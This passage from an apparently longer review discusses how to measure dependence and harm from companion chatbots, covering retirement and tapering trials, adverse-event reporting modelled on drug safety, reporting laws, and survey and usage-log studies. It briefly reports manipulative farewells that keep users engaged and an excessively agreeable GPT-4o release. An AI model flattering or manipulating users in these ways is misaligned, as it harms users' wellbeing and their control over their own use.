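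Investigators who want to measure the user's control should therefore give everyone the same neutral farewell and switch off any messages that invite people back during a pause. But dependence liability includes whatever the product does to keep people using it, such as manipulative farewells. A trial could randomly assign users to the app as sold or to the same app with neutral farewells. Comparing how often each group breaks its limits on use over several weeks would show how much the farewells contribute, which an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show.

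### Measuring the next retirement

A company that plans to retire a model knows the date before its users do, so it could start measuring before it tells them. It could invite a random sample of users into a general study of wellbeing and collect diaries for two weeks before the announcement. It could then randomly assign half of them to lose the model on the planned date and half to lose it four weeks later. Everyone would lose the model eventually, and for those four weeks the later group would provide the comparison that studies of online posts lack:

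effect of losing access = (change in the early group) − (change in the later group)

If distress rose from 30 to 42 points in the early group and from 31 to 36 in the later one, losing access would account for 12 − 5 = 7 points. The other 5 points might be dread that both groups felt after hearing the news. To measure that, the company would also need to follow users of a model it was not retiring.

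Investigators should ask how final the loss seems to users, because Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that perceived finality affects how users make sense of an ending. After GPT-4o returned in August 2025, some users may have hoped that any later removal would also be reversed.

Outages could provide more limited evidence. They happen without warning and regardless of how a user feels that day, so the number of times people try to reconnect would be a rough measure of how much they want access in the first few hours. A programmer with a deadline would also keep trying, so researchers would have to separate companion users from people using the AI for work.

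### What tapering would mean

Doctors taper a drug by lowering the dose in steps. Chatbot use can be tapered in several ways, such as by cutting hours or visits, and the right one depends on the user. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day before it ended their open-ended chats. A cap like that would shorten the long weekend sessions of Maya, the invented story-writer, but it wouldn't help Tom, who would need to cut his number of visits, perhaps from twelve a day to eight and then to four.

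A company could also keep the chatbot available but gradually make it less warm. This might weaken users' attachment, or it might feel to them like a growing rejection. According to Boles, some Replika users took the loss of erotic role-play as a romantic rejection, so a company that makes its chatbot less warm should tell users what it is doing and why.

Advance notice does not taper use, because people can use the product as much as ever, or more, until the last day. It may still help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people warned before an immersive AI conversation ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, an OpenAI community forum summary of the paper by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, recommends notice, a gradual "sunset mode", and readable copies of old chats.

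The activity that replaces the chatbot probably matters too. In the accounts that Shen and colleagues collected from Reddit, among people who tried making real connections, all four who had used chatbots for companionship found it helpful, but none of the three who had used them for escapist role-play did. Writing stories or role-playing with other people seemed to suit the role-players better. Seven accounts are too few to settle this, but a trial could offer both kinds of help.

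To test tapering, investigators would randomly assign people to stop using a companion either all at once or gradually over several weeks, and start follow-up on each person's last day of access. If they started follow-up on the first day of the taper, they would be comparing people who had already stopped with people who were still using the companion.

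## Collecting reports of harm after release

A trial of tapering might follow only a few hundred people, and would probably miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand. New drugs go on sale with the same gap in the evidence, so regulators collect reports from patients, doctors and companies for as long as a drug is on the market, and search them for patterns that no single doctor could see.

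### One drug report, step by step

Suppose a woman takes a new sleeping pill for three months, stops, and lies awake shaking for the next four nights. Her doctor suspects the pill and can report it to either the regulator or the manufacturer. In the United States, manufacturers are legally required to pass such reports on to the regulator. De (2018), in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, put the share of reports that arrive through manufacturers at 95%.

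The report needs an adverse event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. These criteria come from the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international guideline that the European Medicines Agency brought into force in March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration has issued the same text as *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, so Ruth's age would be enough, but a forum username alone would not.

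The company then decides whether the event is both serious and unexpected. If it is, the regulator must receive the report within 15 calendar days. Serious events include death, danger to life, a stay in hospital and lasting disability. They also include other important medical events, and EMA gives "development of dependency or substance use disorder" as an example, so dependence on a drug can count as serious even if the patient isn't hospitalized. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it or describes something milder.

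Staff keep Ruth's own words and code them with terms from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that a computer can count her "awake and shaking" together with another patient's "tremor, no sleep". The FDA stores reports in an international format, which lets agencies exchange them. Ruth's report could end up in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which held more than 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to the resource profile *VigiBase*. The American database was FAERS until March 2026, when the FDA began to merge it with its other systems into one called AEMS. The older systems together processed about 6 million reports a year.

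If Ruth and her doctor both file a report, the database contains two reports of one case. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) warn that unlinked duplicates hinder statistical analysis and can mislead doctors who review the cases. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* describes software for VigiBase that compares pairs of reports by the patient's age and sex, the date the problem began, the events and the medicines. The EMA database holds over 31.2 million reports relating to nearly 17.9 million cases, so counting reports would greatly overstate the number of cases.

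A reviewer then assesses causality, judging whether the pill caused Ruth's symptoms from their timing, her other illnesses and drugs, and what happened when she stopped the pill or took it again. A widely used World Health Organization scheme grades cases from "certain" down to "unlikely". The usual evidence that a drug caused a rash is that the rash clears when the patient stops the drug and returns when she restarts it. Withdrawal symptoms instead begin when she stops and ease when she restarts. Ruth's old insomnia may also have returned, so the company would need to ask her doctor how badly she slept before she took the pill. The guideline recommends a targeted questionnaire for such follow-up.

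A single report is seldom conclusive, so analysts look for a safety signal, a pattern across reports that suggests a possible new harm. A committee at the EMA assesses signals in Europe, and the FDA lists the ones it is examining in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified*. A regulator can respond by changing the label, asking for a study, restricting the drug or removing it from sale, or it can find that the signal was wrong. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026) cites a July 2023 warning about suicidal thoughts with GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A later combined analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 people did not support the warning.

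### Finding a signal without knowing the number of users

A database of drug harm reports has no count of the people who took each drug without trouble, so analysts compare reports about one drug with reports about others. The same method would work for chatbots. In an invented example, a database holds 400 reports about one companion app and 3,000 about all other chatbots.

| Invented database | Distress at lost access | Any other problem | Total |
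|---|---|---|---|
| The companion app | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the app's reports that mention the problem by the share of the other products' reports that do:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 400) / (60 / 3,000) = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

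ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (40 × 2,940) / (360 × 60) ≈ 5.4

The two ratios are close when the problem makes up a small share of all reports. A common rule of thumb is to look further when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation. This app would qualify easily, since the 95% confidence interval for its PRR runs from about 3.4 to 7.4. But a PRR of 5 means only that distress at lost access takes up five times as large a share of the complaints, not that the app's users are five times as likely to suffer.

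Now suppose a newspaper runs a long article about a man who grieved when the app went down for a weekend. Forty other users recognise themselves and report distress they felt months earlier. Drug regulators call these stimulated reports, and EMA tells companies to handle them like any other spontaneous report. The app now has 80 reports of distress out of 440:

PRR = (80 / 440) / (60 / 3,000) ≈ 9.1

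ROR = (80 × 2,940) / (360 × 60) ≈ 10.9

The ratios have roughly doubled, although no more people have been harmed. The confidence interval for the PRR has also risen, to between 6.6 and 12.5, because it accounts for random variation but not for the effect of newspaper coverage on reporting.

The ratio can also fall without any drop in harm. If the company had raised its prices instead, and 400 customers had reported billing problems, distress would have made up 40 of 800 reports and the PRR would have dropped to 2.5.

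Analysts can guard against both mistakes by recording when each event happened as well as when the report arrived. A surge of reports about old events suggests that publicity prompted them, while a surge of reports about new events after an update is more worrying. The forty late reports are still useful because they describe real distress and show that the database had missed at least half of the cases.

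### Why a slow harm may never become a signal

The number of reports depends on three things, and a database contains none of them separately:

reports = users × risk per user × share of cases that someone reports

The same 40 reports from a million users could mean that 4,000 people were distressed and 1% of them reported it, or that 400 were distressed and 10% reported it. The FDA therefore warns that its reports can't establish how often an event occurs. The disclaimer on its new system, quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, also rules out using the data alone to compare products or track changes in rates over time.

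Chatbot companies could supply one of the missing numbers, how many people use the product, because they can count active accounts far more exactly than a drug company can count the people who take its drugs. They still wouldn't know how many harmed users never reported it. To find that out, researchers have to question a defined group of users, including those with no complaints.

Under-reporting is most damaging when the harm is common. De describes the FDA's reports as especially good for events that are otherwise rare or that occur soon after exposure. They are less useful for events with a high background rate, the worsening of an existing condition, and anything that could be a symptom of the condition being treated. Loneliness among users of companion AI can fall into all three of these categories.

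An invented comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year.

- Ten of them would normally have a certain rare psychiatric crisis, and the chatbot triples that number to 30. Families or doctors report half the cases, so reports rise from 5 to 15, which an analyst would probably notice.
- 200,000 of them would normally be lonely, and the chatbot raises that number to 220,000. One lonely person in a thousand files a report, so reports rise from 200 to 220. Random variation alone could easily move the count by 14 in either direction.

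The chatbot has made 20,000 more people lonely and put 20 more into crisis, and the analyst sees only the crises.

Dependence is also harder to report because it has no first day. Ruth can name the night her symptoms began, but Tom, the invented companion user, could hardly say when his habit became a problem, and he might blame himself instead of the app. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, notes that the reports it draws on favour acute events that suit a lawsuit or a news story over harms that are private, slow or so common that people regard them as normal.

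### What people have reported about chatbots so far

Reiter (2026) noted in *AI in Healthcare* in April that Britain and many other countries require harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices to be reported to the government, and that there was no comparable requirement for chatbots. Volunteers run the nearest equivalents for chatbots, including the Human Line Project, a support group that collects accounts of harm through a form on its website.

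*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the group's reports from August 2025 to February 2026. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians working in pairs found signs of delusions in 55.1% of the reports, social isolation in 56.8%, lost sleep in 15.7% and compulsive chatbot use in 13.0%.

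The fourfold difference between reports of delusions and reports of compulsive use is not a reliable measure of how often chatbots cause each. People chose whether to report, and the form affected what they mentioned. It required relatives to say whether the person thought the AI was conscious, but it had no question about failed attempts to cut down and included "addictions" only as a box to tick in a list of harms. The clinicians also found addiction hard to identify from short accounts, and their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52).

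For anyone designing a reporting system, the most useful finding is that the answers depended heavily on who gave them. Isolation was 53.9 percentage points more common in second-hand reports than in first-hand ones. The published totals are consistent with isolation in 76 of the 90 second-hand reports and 29 of the 95 first-hand ones. Relatives may notice isolation that the user doesn't, or they may report mainly the worst cases. Morrin and colleagues raise both possibilities about second-hand reports in general. Relatives also answered a direct question about isolation, which would have prompted them to mention it.

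In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released an excessively agreeable version of GPT-4o and introduced memory across chats that April, but they add that chatbot use was growing anyway. The pattern may also reflect the survey's opening in August 2025, since people tend to report recent events. The researchers fairly describe their results as preliminary signal detection.

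Journalists are another source of reports. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57.4%) concerned a death by suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These figures count articles, so a death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times as much as a death covered by one. They measure press coverage and are almost useless for estimating the risk to a user.

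The evidence in the articles was also weak. Thirty-four relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical records. Only 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what happened. Of the 45 articles with any information about legal action, 42 mentioned lawsuits, which suggests that cases often became news because of court filings.

Chung and colleagues searched for words such as "suicide", "psychosis", "self harm" and "hospitalization", and none of their search terms referred to dependence, addiction or loneliness. Even so, nine articles described the user as emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The review probably missed people who were dependent but suffered no worse harm, because their cases were unlikely to make the news and the search would probably not have found any articles about them.

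Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), an earlier collection of cases from academic databases and the media, also lacks cases of addiction. It describes particular incidents of suicide, psychosis and violence, but its entry on "addiction" contains only a prediction that the problem will be extensive.

### Proposals for a permanent system

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes the term "digital adverse event" for what such a reporting system would collect. It defines the term as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, that follows interaction with a digital system, whether or not that system caused it. It proposes classifying each event by type of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the digital system's features. Its examples include emotional dependence and social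 withdrawal as well as psychosis.

The same paper introduces the term "digital psychopathovigilance" for the systematic identification and study of these events. The term has an advantage over the popular label "AI psychosis", which implies a cause and excludes people who are dependent but not deluded. The main weakness is that the categories are preliminary. Two reviewers might disagree especially about the presumed mechanism, because they have to guess the cause before anyone has investigated it.

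*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report side effects of medicines, to collect reports of harm from chatbots. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and families.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that companies share anonymised data with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. Such cases would also be useful for studying dependence, because researchers who see only the people who came to harm can't tell which early patterns of use are warning signs and which are harmless.

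Researchers could also look for cases instead of waiting for people to report them. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* searched for reports of harm among patients of a large psychiatric service. This avoids some of the effects of publicity, but it finds only people who are already ill enough to be patients and whose chatbot use somebody recorded.

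### A report form for chatbots

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template for reporting AI incidents of every kind, from faulty facial recognition to vehicle crashes. The template has fields for the model's name and version, how people were using it, and the suspected contributing factors. A form for dependence needs more detail about the user's life before, during and after use. The draft form below includes entries for Tom.

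| Field | What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | User, relative, clinician or company, and what they saw for themselves | Tom |
| Product | App, model version and date of the last update | Companion app, June version, one update since he joined |
| Settings | Memory, persona and notifications | Memory on, "friend" persona, evening reminders on |
| Pattern of use | Months of use, visits a day, minutes a visit, time of night | Two months, twelve visits a day, five minutes each, often after midnight |
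| Prior state | Sleep, mood, loneliness, contact with others and treatment before first use | Anxious about work, slept seven and a half hours, regular dinners with his sister |
| What changed | Harms and benefits, with the rough week each began | Six hours' sleep since week five, no dinners since week six, calmer for a while after each chat |
| Stopping | Attempts to cut down, and what happened without access | Three attempts, each over within days; anxious during an outage, calm minutes after it ended |
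| Transcript | Optional, for dates the user chooses, with other people's names removed | The two weeks around his last attempt |

The entry on stopping would help a reviewer most. Tom's distress began when he lost access to the app and ended when he got it back. This is consistent with withdrawal, but also with losing his usual way of calming down. A reviewer might reasonably call a causal link "possible" and ask how he coped with anxiety before he had the app.

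Few users know which version of a model they are talking to, so the app should fill in the product, settings and usage fields if the user agrees. A report button inside the app would make this easy but wouldn't be enough, since participants in the British trial pressed theirs only for technical faults. The app could also invite a report when users are likely to be thinking about dependence, such as when they delete their account or return soon after deleting it.

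#### Who should report

Tom knows how often he tried to stop, but may not see himself as harmed. His sister knows about the missed dinners but not the visits after midnight. His doctor could judge whether an anxiety disorder came first, but only if Tom mentioned the chatbot. The company has the logs, but also a commercial reason not to examine them closely. A system that accepted reports from only one of these sources would get a distorted picture, as the gap between first-hand and second-hand accounts in the Human Line data suggests.

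Accepting all of them would create duplicates that are unusually hard to find. If Tom's sister also filed a report, she would probably date the problem from the first dinner he missed, while he would date it from his first bad night. Many reporters would give no date. Only 33 of the 95 first-hand reports and 53 of the 90 second-hand reports in the Human Line data included when the harm began, which is one of the main things VigiBase's software compares. A random case number, which Tom could share with his sister and doctor, would solve much of the problem.

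#### Privacy

Drug companies must regularly check the websites and apps they control for mentions of side effects. Applied literally, the same rule would require a chatbot company to search every private conversation, because those conversations take place on its own platform. Software could search them and report only totals, but users who knew about it might stop confiding in the chatbot or move to a product with no monitoring. It would be fairer to publish totals from automated searches and require a user's consent before any of their conversations left the company.

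Transcripts need stricter protection than the rest of the form. A companion chat may contain sexual material, medical history and friends' secrets, shared without their consent. Reviewers could keep transcripts separate from the public database, which would hold only coded answers. Users should also be able to report to an independent body without telling the company, since someone who fears losing a companion has a strong reason not to report harm.

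The Human Line Project removed names and contact details from its reports before passing them on. This protected the people in the reports, but it also meant that Morrin and colleagues could not ask anyone follow-up questions. An independent body could keep the contact details and forward researchers' questions.

*Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) sets out minimum standards for British clinical trials of digital mental health tools. These standards do not cover general-purpose chatbots on sale to the public.

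### Which reporting duties exist now

Sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Most chatbot bills include reporting requirements, such as annual reports on safety metrics and adverse incidents, and they concentrate on crises. New York's law, the first, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, which is a duty to respond to the user rather than to tell the authorities.

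California's SB 243, which many other states have copied, does require reporting. As enacted in October 2025, it makes operators of companion chatbots file an annual report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services and describe the operator's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Tom has never mentioned suicide, so he would not appear in the report. The number of referrals also doesn't measure how many people came to harm, since it rises when the software gets better at spotting a crisis.

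California's separate law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, sets a 15-day reporting deadline like the one for drugs. The deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury caused by a developer's loss of control over a model, but not to dependence.

The clearest example of the gap is a Virginia bill, SB 796, which the legislature considered in 2026 but did not pass. It would have required large chatbot operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. It would also have required operators to report certain incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, but these were limited to deaths, suicide attempts, severe injuries and psychiatric emergencies. Operators would not have had to report dependence alone, however many dependent users they identified. The drug guideline, by contrast, lists dependency as an example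 of a serious event.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two relevant duties. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Ordinary companion apps aren't on the high-risk list, so this duty would seldom apply to them. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated, though its complaint that the Act overlooks mental health is more justified.

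The Act defines a serious incident partly as one that leads to a person's death or to serious harm to their health. Severe dependence might qualify if it made someone ill, but the definition doesn't mention dependence, and a provider could easily decide that lost sleep and cancelled dinners don't qualify. Article 55 also places the reporting duty on the company that provides the model. When a small companion app runs on another company's model, users will complain to the app, and the model's provider may never hear about it.

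A chatbot that a company sells as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device, in which case the existing rules on reporting device incidents apply. Those rules usually wouldn't cover the same conversations on a general-purpose assistant, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what the company says it is for.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia try again, and one of its options would come closer to covering dependence than any of these duties. Companies would send the state's behavioural health department an annual report on user complaints. Users could complain about anything, including being unable to stop using the chatbot, but the reports would cover only people who had decided that the chatbot was the problem.

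## Following users over time with surveys and usage records

Usage records include people who never complain about a chatbot, and some of them may also agree to answer a survey. Researchers can use both to estimate how many users show signs of dependence. If they follow the same people for long enough, they can also study whether the chatbot contributed to the dependence, though this is much harder.

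### How many users show signs of attachment

In the best-known estimate, published in October 2025, OpenAI found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages in a given week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converted these shares into 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week. That averages only four or five such messages per person, so most of what these people write to ChatGPT may look ordinary.

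OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of users' attachment to ChatGPT, although it has replaced the everyday model several times since. It warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved. The estimate also doesn't measure dependence, so it would miss someone who can't stop using ChatGPT but never mentions it.

An estimate like this relies on a classifier, which is software that sorts users or messages into categories. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly does not flag. In an invented example, 0.15% of a million users are truly attached, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%.

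| Invented example | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,997 | 3,197 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 996,503 | 996,803 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.32% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 37.5% of the people it flags are attached. False alarms outnumber true cases because attachment is rare, as with the questionnaire cut-off discussed earlier. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote.

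A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.0012 / 0.798, or 0.15%. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimate or say whether it had made such a correction. If 0.15% was the uncorrected share and the sensitivity was 80%, the corrected share of attached users would be 0.06% at a specificity of 99.9% and 0.18% at 99.99%. A difference of 0.09 percentage points in specificity therefore changes the estimate almost threefold.

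The error rates are also hard to measure. Researchers could interview a few hundred flagged users and quickly learn how many are true cases. But if they interviewed 2,000 unflagged users in the example, they would expect to find fewer than one of the 300 people the classifier missed.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show signs of attachment every week, to 7.8%, if different people do each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting the separate accounts it flags over twelve months. It could also report how many of those accounts it flags week after week, since persistent attachment is more relevant to dependence than signs of attachment in a single week.

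### Why a share of conversations is not a share of people

Other company figures are shares of conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning that people came to Claude for emotional or psychological needs such as advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) relays a New York Times report that people ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations.

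A question about whether to take a job counts as guidance but may involve no emotional need. These numbers therefore don't show that emotional use has grown fivefold since 2025 or that ChatGPT users are needier than Claude users.

Surveys produce much higher numbers. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Almost half of those in severe psychological distress had done so.

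The share of conversations that are emotional and the share of users who have them can differ, and both figures can be right. Suppose 100 users have 1,000 conversations in a month, and 30 of the conversations are emotional. If 30 users had one each, 3% of conversations were emotional and 30% of users had an emotional conversation. If one user had all 30, the share of conversations is still 3%, but the share of users is only 1%. The second case is more worrying for anyone studying dependence, but the share of conversations can't distinguish it from the first.

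For its 2026 study, Anthropic filtered a million conversations by unique user, leaving about 639,000. This stops a few very active people from dominating the results. But if the filter kept one conversation per person, someone who asked for guidance in one conversation out of ten had a one-in-ten chance of being counted as someone who asks for guidance. The 2025 study did not analyse individual users or follow anyone over time, and Anthropic acknowledges that this made emotional dependence difficult to study. It found that people's messages tended to become slightly more positive during a supportive conversation, but this could be equally true of someone who needs such a conversation every night to sleep.

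### OpenAI's records of heavy users

OpenAI has followed individual users by combining usage records with a survey. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports this study, which accompanied the 28-day trial of ChatGPT. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, or over 4 million according to the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, without anyone reading them. The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence on the chatbot for support.

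The study compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to it, with a random sample of voice users. Heavy users entered the study on a day when they ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages. Their conversations triggered every classifier more often than the random sample's did, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

Emotional use was also very uneven among the heavy users. Of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority had almost no conversations with emotional signs, according to most classifiers. The top tenth showed such signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across users would be a poor measure of this group, and a random sample of a few hundred users might include hardly any of them.

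Phang and colleagues then followed heavy users for three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of flagged conversations. For most people the line was flat or sloped downwards, while a small group became steadily more emotional. People entered the study on one of their busiest days. If that day was also unusually emotional, an ordinary month afterwards would look like a decline, so the downward slopes don't prove that attachment usually fades. The lines also cover only people who used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, roughly the top half of the heavy users.

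The upward slopes are just as hard to interpret. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a life event, had caused the change.

The survey produced 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Differences between the groups were small. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. Answering the survey was voluntary. Voice mode had at first been available only on phones, but the survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so people who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone would not have seen it.

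Among about 400 people with both survey answers and usage records, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which the classifiers found emotional signs. This agreement gives some reason to trust the classifiers as a rough guide to groups of users, but not to diagnose individuals.

### Loneliness as a cause and a consequence

Lonely people may look for company in a chatbot, and time spent with a chatbot may make people lonelier. Either would produce a link between chatbot use and loneliness, so the link alone can't show which is happening.

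Earlier loneliness can strongly confound comparisons between users and non-users. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them use a companion app, compared with a tenth of the other 800. A year later, 70% of the lonely people are still lonely and 10% of the others have become lonely, whether or not they used the app. Of the 180 users, 78 (43%) are now lonely, compared with 142 (17%) of the 820 non-users. Users are two and a half times as likely to be lonely, even though the app had no effect.

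Confounding can also hide an effect. In a single survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Chatbots may make no difference to loneliness, or lonelier people may use them more and get some relief, so that the two effects cancel out.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least establish what came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes at each survey. These included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

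People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by arguing that a sense of being connected to other people is part of someone's self-image and changes slowly, while feelings of isolation come and go. This is plausible, but the evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness then rests on a single survey question, in analyses that Folk and Dunn describe as exploratory.

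They also asked about major life events, such as a break-up or a move, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use. Such events are therefore less likely to explain the link, but a quarrel with a friend or gradually developing depression still could, since neither would count as a major event.

*Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence on whether heavy use or low wellbeing came first. People who used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later, including some who had not begun with that purpose. But their initial use had no significant direct link to their wellbeing a year later. At the end of the year, heavy users tended to have lower wellbeing, which seemed to be explained mostly by their spending less time with people in person. The researchers measured all three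 in the same final survey, so the unhappiest people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to the app.

### Early signs of problematic use

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (November 2026), Suh, Hadley and Saha looked for warning signs that appear before a problem develops. They contacted people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024, and 114 answered a survey a year later. The researchers already knew why these people had wanted to use AI at the end of the experiment, and now asked about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life.

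People who had any wish to use AI for company or escape in 2024 scored about half a point higher a year later on a five-point scale of problematic use than those with none. Stronger motives of every kind, even practical ones such as learning, predicted higher scores. This link between motivation and problematic use seemed to depend more on what people used AI for than on how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link for overall motivation, while frequency of use accounted for 18%.

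These percentages probably overstate the link between emotional use and problematic use, because Suh and colleagues measured both in the same survey with overlapping questions. The scale they adapted counts turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of a problem, so a person who uses AI to manage feelings scores higher on both measures almost by definition.

The researchers also left out two questions from the original scale because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. One was about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable, and the other was about failed attempts to cut down. These are arguably the two most important questions for a study of dependence, so the outcome measured is closer to general trouble with AI than to emotional dependence.

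Few participants had much of a problem. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven scored above the midpoint. Nobody had answered the scale in 2024, so some of the seven may have had the same problem before anyone asked about their motives. The study gives good reason to ask new users what they want from a chatbot, but it can't show that participants' motives led to their problems.

In the original experiment, the researchers assigned some participants to at least ten minutes a day of social and emotional conversation with AI. A year later, this group did not differ significantly from the others, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could have missed a fairly large effect.

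### Why cross-lagged correlations don't establish cause

Researchers often analyse repeated surveys with a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is above zero, people who used chatbots more ended up lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but used them less. If d is above zero, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. Because a cause has to come before its effect, following people over time gives better evidence of causation than a single survey, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

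One event can cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness, as with the invented break-up in the 28-day trial. The chatbot use may come before the loneliness, for example if someone starts talking to a chatbot in May about a partner who is due to move out in August.

Imprecise questions cause a less obvious problem. Suppose everyone's true loneliness stays the same all year and chatbots have no effect on it, but lonelier people use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.4. A single question measures loneliness imprecisely, so two answers from the same person have a correlation of only 0.6. When the model adjusts for the first answer, it removes only part of the true loneliness. Chatbot use carries some of the rest, because lonely people use chatbots more. The model then gives

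b = 0.31 × (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.31²) ≈ 0.14

where 0.31 is the correlation between chatbot use and the imprecise answer. People whose use is one standard deviation above average would seem to become 0.14 standard deviations lonelier because of the chatbot, although nothing has happened to them. With a better questionnaire, whose answers have a correlation of 0.9, the false effect shrinks to about 0.04.

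This might partly explain why Folk and Dunn found the effect with a single question but not with the broader scale. A model that compares each person with their own average would avoid the problem in this example, but not when loneliness itself rises and falls, because an imprecise question also misses some of those changes.

### Study designs that come closer to a trial

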